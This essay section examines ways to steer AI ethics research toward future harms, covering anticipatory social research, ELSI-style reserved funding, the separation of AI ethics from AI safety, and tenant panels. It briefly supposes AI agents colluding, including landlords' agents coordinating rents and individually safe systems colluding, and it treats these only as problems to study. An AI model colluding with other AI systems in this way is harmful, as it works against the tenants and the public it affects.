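The sociologist Alondra Nelson and her colleague David Banks made a broader proposal in 2018 for the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. In *Concept Note Detailing Anticipatory Social Research* (Nelson and Banks, 2021), they argued that social scientists keep falling behind events because they are trained to solve problems one at a time. They preferred what the historian of science Andrew Pickering calls "tuning", in which a group decides what good conditions would look like, watches for departures from them and responds. For example, a public health team is tuning when it monitors a whole population, whereas developing a vaccine solves one problem.

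In AI research, this might mean following the same 2,000 tenants every year, before and after their landlords adopt AI agents. Researchers would record how much rent the tenants pay, how often they move and whether they can reach a person when the heating fails. If something got worse, researchers could compare it with records from before the change, which an auditor who arrived after a scandal would not have.

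Following people for years deals with the shortage of data better than most proposals do, but it is expensive and only works for harms that show up in something the researchers thought to measure. Nelson and Banks suggested a "Science Corps" of graduate students and new PhDs who would train in community organising and then work for local groups that had asked for help. They gave no budget or results because their note was a plan.

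Nelson and Banks rejected the idea that good science must be free of politics, and wanted projects to take political realities into account. Scientists who value political neutrality will object, and so may people who disagree about what good conditions are. For example, a landlord and a tenant could disagree about whether a rise in rents is a problem.

### Studies prepared in advance

A research team could also design a study before anyone needs it. The team would choose a capability, such as an AI agent's ability to negotiate a tenancy without help, then write the questionnaires and arrange ethics approval and agreements with housing charities. It would start collecting data once agents passed a test specified in advance. Lazar's idea of standard operating procedures for transformative AI is similar but more ambitious, because he also wants moral and political theories ready.

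The main benefit is speed. If preparation saves six months, the researchers can start while landlords are still deciding how to use the agents, and might be able to influence their decisions.

Some preparation will be wasted. Suppose ten teams each spend £30,000 preparing to study a different AI capability, and only two of the capabilities arrive. The preparation then costs £150,000 for each study that goes ahead, which might be reasonable for a harm affecting millions of tenants but not for a minor nuisance. Plans also go out of date, so somebody has to revise them.

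Medicine provides a precedent. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, British funders paid for several studies that researchers kept on standby, and some of these were adapted for Covid-19 in 2020. Influenza researchers knew roughly what the next pandemic would involve, but ethicists preparing for a new kind of AI know much less about what to expect. A study designed for the wrong harm could distract from the actual harm when it appears. Preparing for powerful AI could also lend credence to hype, as Lazar acknowledges in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

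### The Human Genome Project's 5%

The best precedent for funding research into future problems is the Human Genome Project's programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). James Watson, the project's first director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in 1988 that part of the budget would go to ethics. According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), the share began at 3% and reached 5% in 1991, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the NIH. The Department of Energy, which ran the project jointly, gave a steady 3%.

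By the end of the 1999 financial year the two agencies had spent about $76 million. The NIH programme continued after the genome project ended, and in 2020 it spent $22 million, including about $4 million on training. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, describe it as the only federal programme of its kind that Congress has required for a particular scientific project.

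ELSI funding produced research on future harms. In 1990, more than a decade before scientists finished sequencing the human genome, the programme invited work on unfair treatment by insurers and employers, on privacy, and on tests for diseases that doctors couldn't treat. ELSI scholars have since written thousands of articles and books. Dolan and colleagues say there was virtually no earlier literature on how to think about the social effects of a new technology, apart from some narrow assessments and sociological studies.

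The programme's effect on policy is harder to establish. Dolan and colleagues credit it with contributing to a 1996 health insurance law, to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and to a report used as evidence in a Supreme Court case against gene patents. But legislators had other reasons to act, and Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds. *Invigorating ELSI* (2025) describes the programme's policy impact as still controversial after 35 years.

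One reason for the controversy is that nobody settled who should turn the research into policy. At first the programme had a working group with its own task forces, and its recommendations on insurance reached the White House. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. The group's head, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned and accused the institute of interfering. The group ended after an outside evaluation, and later advisers mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the group's independence, since other committees took over some of its policy work.

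Critics had suspected from the start that the programme existed to protect the project. *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports that bioethicists feared it would shield the project from public criticism, while genome scientists feared it would police them. Andrews reported hearing Watson say that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Karabin and colleagues also concluded that the later practice of placing ethicists inside large scientific teams grew out of efforts to contain the programme, and that it limited the topics ethicists could study and the methods they could use.

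The distraction argument came up in genetics too. Some bioethicists worried that ELSI money would draw scholars away from more pressing medical problems, and Fabi and Goldberg later argued that funders' focus on emerging technologies disproportionately harms people of colour. Reserving money for future harms therefore means that somebody studies them, but it doesn't end the dispute about priorities.

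### What a similar share would mean for AI

The genome project was a public project with a budget that Congress controlled. AI has no single budget, so 5% could mean very different amounts:

| 5% of what | Amount |
|---|---|
| An imaginary public programme that spends £200 million on AI research | £10 million a year |
| The $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2023 | $1.26 billion |

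The second figure is 57 times what the NIH spent on ELSI in 2020. If each researcher costs $200,000 a year, it would pay for 6,300 of them, far more than AI ethics could train quickly. Much of the investment in AI also goes to chips and electricity, so a share of that investment is a poor guide to how much ethics research is useful. A funder would do better to decide how many studies it needs and then work out the cost.

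Nelson and Banks said in 2018 that major science funders set aside less than 1% of their budgets for the social effects of new technologies. Raising that share from 1% to 5% would give the hypothetical public programme another £8 million a year. Ethicists could then study future harms without giving up any audits, unless the money came out of existing ethics grants, in which case the distraction argument would apply in full.

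In *An ELSI for AI*, Nelson (2025) proposes applying the genome project's approach to AI. She opens with harms that have already come to light, including those alleged in the 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI. These make a strong case for action, but a programme justified by known harms might spend all its money on them. To change the balance of research, a funder would have to reserve part of the money, perhaps a third, for harms nobody has documented.

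AI companies could pay for such work, but they would have the same conflict of interest as the genome institute, with less public oversight. Mateos-Garcia thought that Google's dismissal of Gebru cast serious doubt on whether companies can assess their own systems impartially. He proposed that universities, governments and charities study the questions that need independence, and that company researchers study those that need inside knowledge.

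Public research councils are the obvious independent funders. UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research* reports that its arts and humanities council incorporated recommendations from a study of research ethics committees into a new Responsible AI programme. It also mentions work on how public funders could encourage questions about wider effects on society. But governments often want their AI industries to grow, and a minister who has promised growth may not welcome a study that casts doubt on it. Foundations can be independent too, provided their money isn't invested in AI companies.

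A separate body could also collect a levy from large AI developers and distribute the money. This would raise funds from the industry without letting it choose the research topics. Companies would presumably object to the cost, and the body would need protection from both governments and companies. The ELSI dispute suggests that nobody who runs AI research should be able to veto a project, and that someone other than the grant-holders should be responsible for turning results into policy.

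### How rarely ethics and safety papers engage

More money wouldn't by itself get ethicists and safety researchers to work on problems that fall between their fields. Roytburg and Miller showed that the two groups seldom write papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether the two groups discuss each other's ideas, using 3,555 papers published or posted up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers were all those from FAccT and AIES since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers, which included preprints, came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

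A language model read the full texts and gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* measured how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields. *Integration* measured how far it combined their concerns, methods or ways of framing problems. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, which gave four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
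|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 1,690 | about 1,680 | 3,373 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |

(Some of the figures for each field come from multiplying out published percentages, and 19 papers had no full text available.)

In radical confrontation, authors attack the other field's assumptions, for example by arguing that fears about the distant future obscure what current systems do to people. In compartmentalised coexistence, they present both fields' concerns without examining where the fields disagree. In critical bridging, they acknowledge the disagreements and still look for work the fields can do together. The other 95.4% of papers are disengaged.

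That figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores don't measure whether an omission was deliberate. A paper that compares two measures of bias in lending would count as disengaged, even though it has little reason to mention loss of control. About a quarter of ethics papers and two-fifths of safety papers referred to the other field, mostly in passing. It would help to know how often papers in other neighbouring fields, such as economics and sociology, engage with each other.

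The counts for the smaller groups are also less certain than they look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including 100 of the disengaged ones. At first their agreement with the model was modest (kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't an independent check. If the model wrongly classed 2% of the disengaged papers, 67 papers would be in the wrong group, which is more than the total number of bridging papers they found.

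The fields engage with each other mostly on questions of values and rarely on engineering. About a third of the papers in the two high-engagement modes dealt with moral reasoning, and a similar share dealt with how models learn what people want. Among disengaged papers, the share was a tenth for each subject. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with protecting models from attack, but none of the bridging papers did.

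### Shared problems without a merger

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five problems for joint work:

- **What tests can prove.** Researchers in both fields complain that benchmarks often don't measure what people claim they measure.
- **How safeguards interact.** Some methods for reducing toxic language have made models treat marginalised groups worse, and protecting privacy can make a model harder to defend against attack.
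- **Who should have access to powerful models.** Safety researchers worry about misuse of models that anyone can download, while ethicists worry about who controls the alternatives and who can afford them.
- **How many AI systems behave together.** Systems that are safe individually might collude, or all fail at once because they share components.
- **How to supervise companies that are racing each other.** Researchers in both fields mostly agree that competition weakens precautions, but disagree about whether promises to cooperate can be made credible.

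The first two would mainly improve research on current systems. The fourth would do most to turn ethics towards future harms, because it includes subjects such as landlords' AI agents coordinating rents. An ethicist could identify which tenants are vulnerable, and a safety researcher could test when the agents start to collude. A joint project might cost little more than two separate ones, but it would need reviewers who could judge both halves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest shared standards for peer review, joint PhD programmes and joint teams that probe models for weaknesses. As a cheaper first step, researchers could state their priorities more clearly, which Prunkl and Whittlestone think would help them find more chances to collaborate.

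Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't want the two communities to merge, and doubt that they could, since the communities have different priorities and sources of funding. A merger might also be harmful, because separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry and a forced synthesis could dilute both. Some of the communities' disagreements are about values, and an official common position might only hide them. Confrontation can also be useful, because it exposes whose evidence counts and which problems funders take seriously.

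These are good reasons to prefer joint projects to merging into a single field. For example, if an ethicist and a safety researcher had to agree on every paper about open models, they might publish only the bland conclusions that neither disputed. But nobody has shown that bridging papers lead to better research or fewer harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also leave out the influence of funding, which they say may be a main cause of the most hostile disputes. If so, a list of shared problems won't do much to settle those disputes.

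### Who gets to imagine the future

In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for combining DNA from different species. An activist group called Science for the People, which included prominent scientists, objected that the public had no say. It compared leaving the decision to the biologists with asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarettes. Karabin and colleagues describe a related criticism, that the meeting treated the risks as technical and neglected social and political questions.

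The genome project's ethics programme was only slightly more open. One early critic complained that it excluded every citizen who couldn't write a grant application. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) explains that Nelson thinks community engagement has to be central to an ethics programme for AI. In a 2026 essay, she also asks which futures social science could help bring about, a question on which researchers have no special authority.

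AI safety and AI ethics each have half of what is needed to consult the public about distant futures. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, only safety papers described a world after the arrival of human-level general AI, and almost only ethics papers used participatory methods, so the two were rarely combined. Whittlestone noticed a similar problem with methods, which tend to offer either deep expertise or wide participation.

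A study of AI agents in housing could combine tenants' views with engineers' predictions in stages. First, 30 tenants would say what they value about renting and what they fear, before hearing any predictions. Engineers would then describe two or three things agents might soon be able to do, and explain how often current agents fail. The tenants would work out how each would affect people like them, and researchers would design studies of the most serious possibilities. Finally, the tenants would help decide which studies to fund. Paying the tenants £100 a day each for four days would cost £12,000, plus travel, childcare and staff.

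The first stage matters because whoever writes the opening scenario decides much of what people will discuss. If a company began by describing an agent that finds flats faster, the tenants might talk about speed and never mention that they want to meet the landlord. However, wider participation wouldn't remove every distortion. *AI Futures Literacy* (2022) warns that cognitive biases affect how people think about the future, and tenants presumably have them as much as engineers do.

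A company or ministry could also use such a panel to deflect criticism, by consulting tenants and then ignoring them. Publishing the panel's recommendations with a reply to each would make this harder. The tenants might also decide that future harms should wait, since someone facing eviction because of a faulty credit check could reasonably want researchers to fix that first. Participation would give research on the future a better claim to represent the people it is about, but it could easily leave the field more focused on the present.

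### Causes and remedies

The last column of this table rates the evidence that each remedy would turn research towards future harms. That evidence is often weaker than the evidence for the cause the remedy addresses.

| Cause of the imbalance | Possible remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about whether anyone can know enough | Medium-term and conditional questions, with mechanisms people can check | Weak to moderate: some early warnings were right, but nobody has a fair success rate |
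| Fear of neglecting people already harmed | Additional money, so that audits continue | Weak: follows from the argument, but untested |
| Work that starts only once a product exists | Study of the direction of AI research | Weak: a plausible argument and a few examples |
| Lack of training and methods | Teaching, outside specialists and early review | Moderate for noticing more harms, weak for preventing them |
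| Reviewers and funders who want data | A reserved share of research budgets | Moderate: it produced much research in genetics, with disputed effects on policy |
| Dependence on AI companies | Public funders, or a levy that an independent body distributes | Weak: the conflict of interest is clear, but the remedy is untested |
| Separation of ethics from safety | Joint projects on a few shared problems | Weak: the separation is well documented, but not the benefits of ending it |
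| Results that arrive too late | Long-running surveys, and studies prepared in advance | Weak for AI: there is a medical precedent |
| Few people involved in imagining the future | Paid panels of affected people who help to choose the questions | Weak, and it might strengthen the focus on the present |
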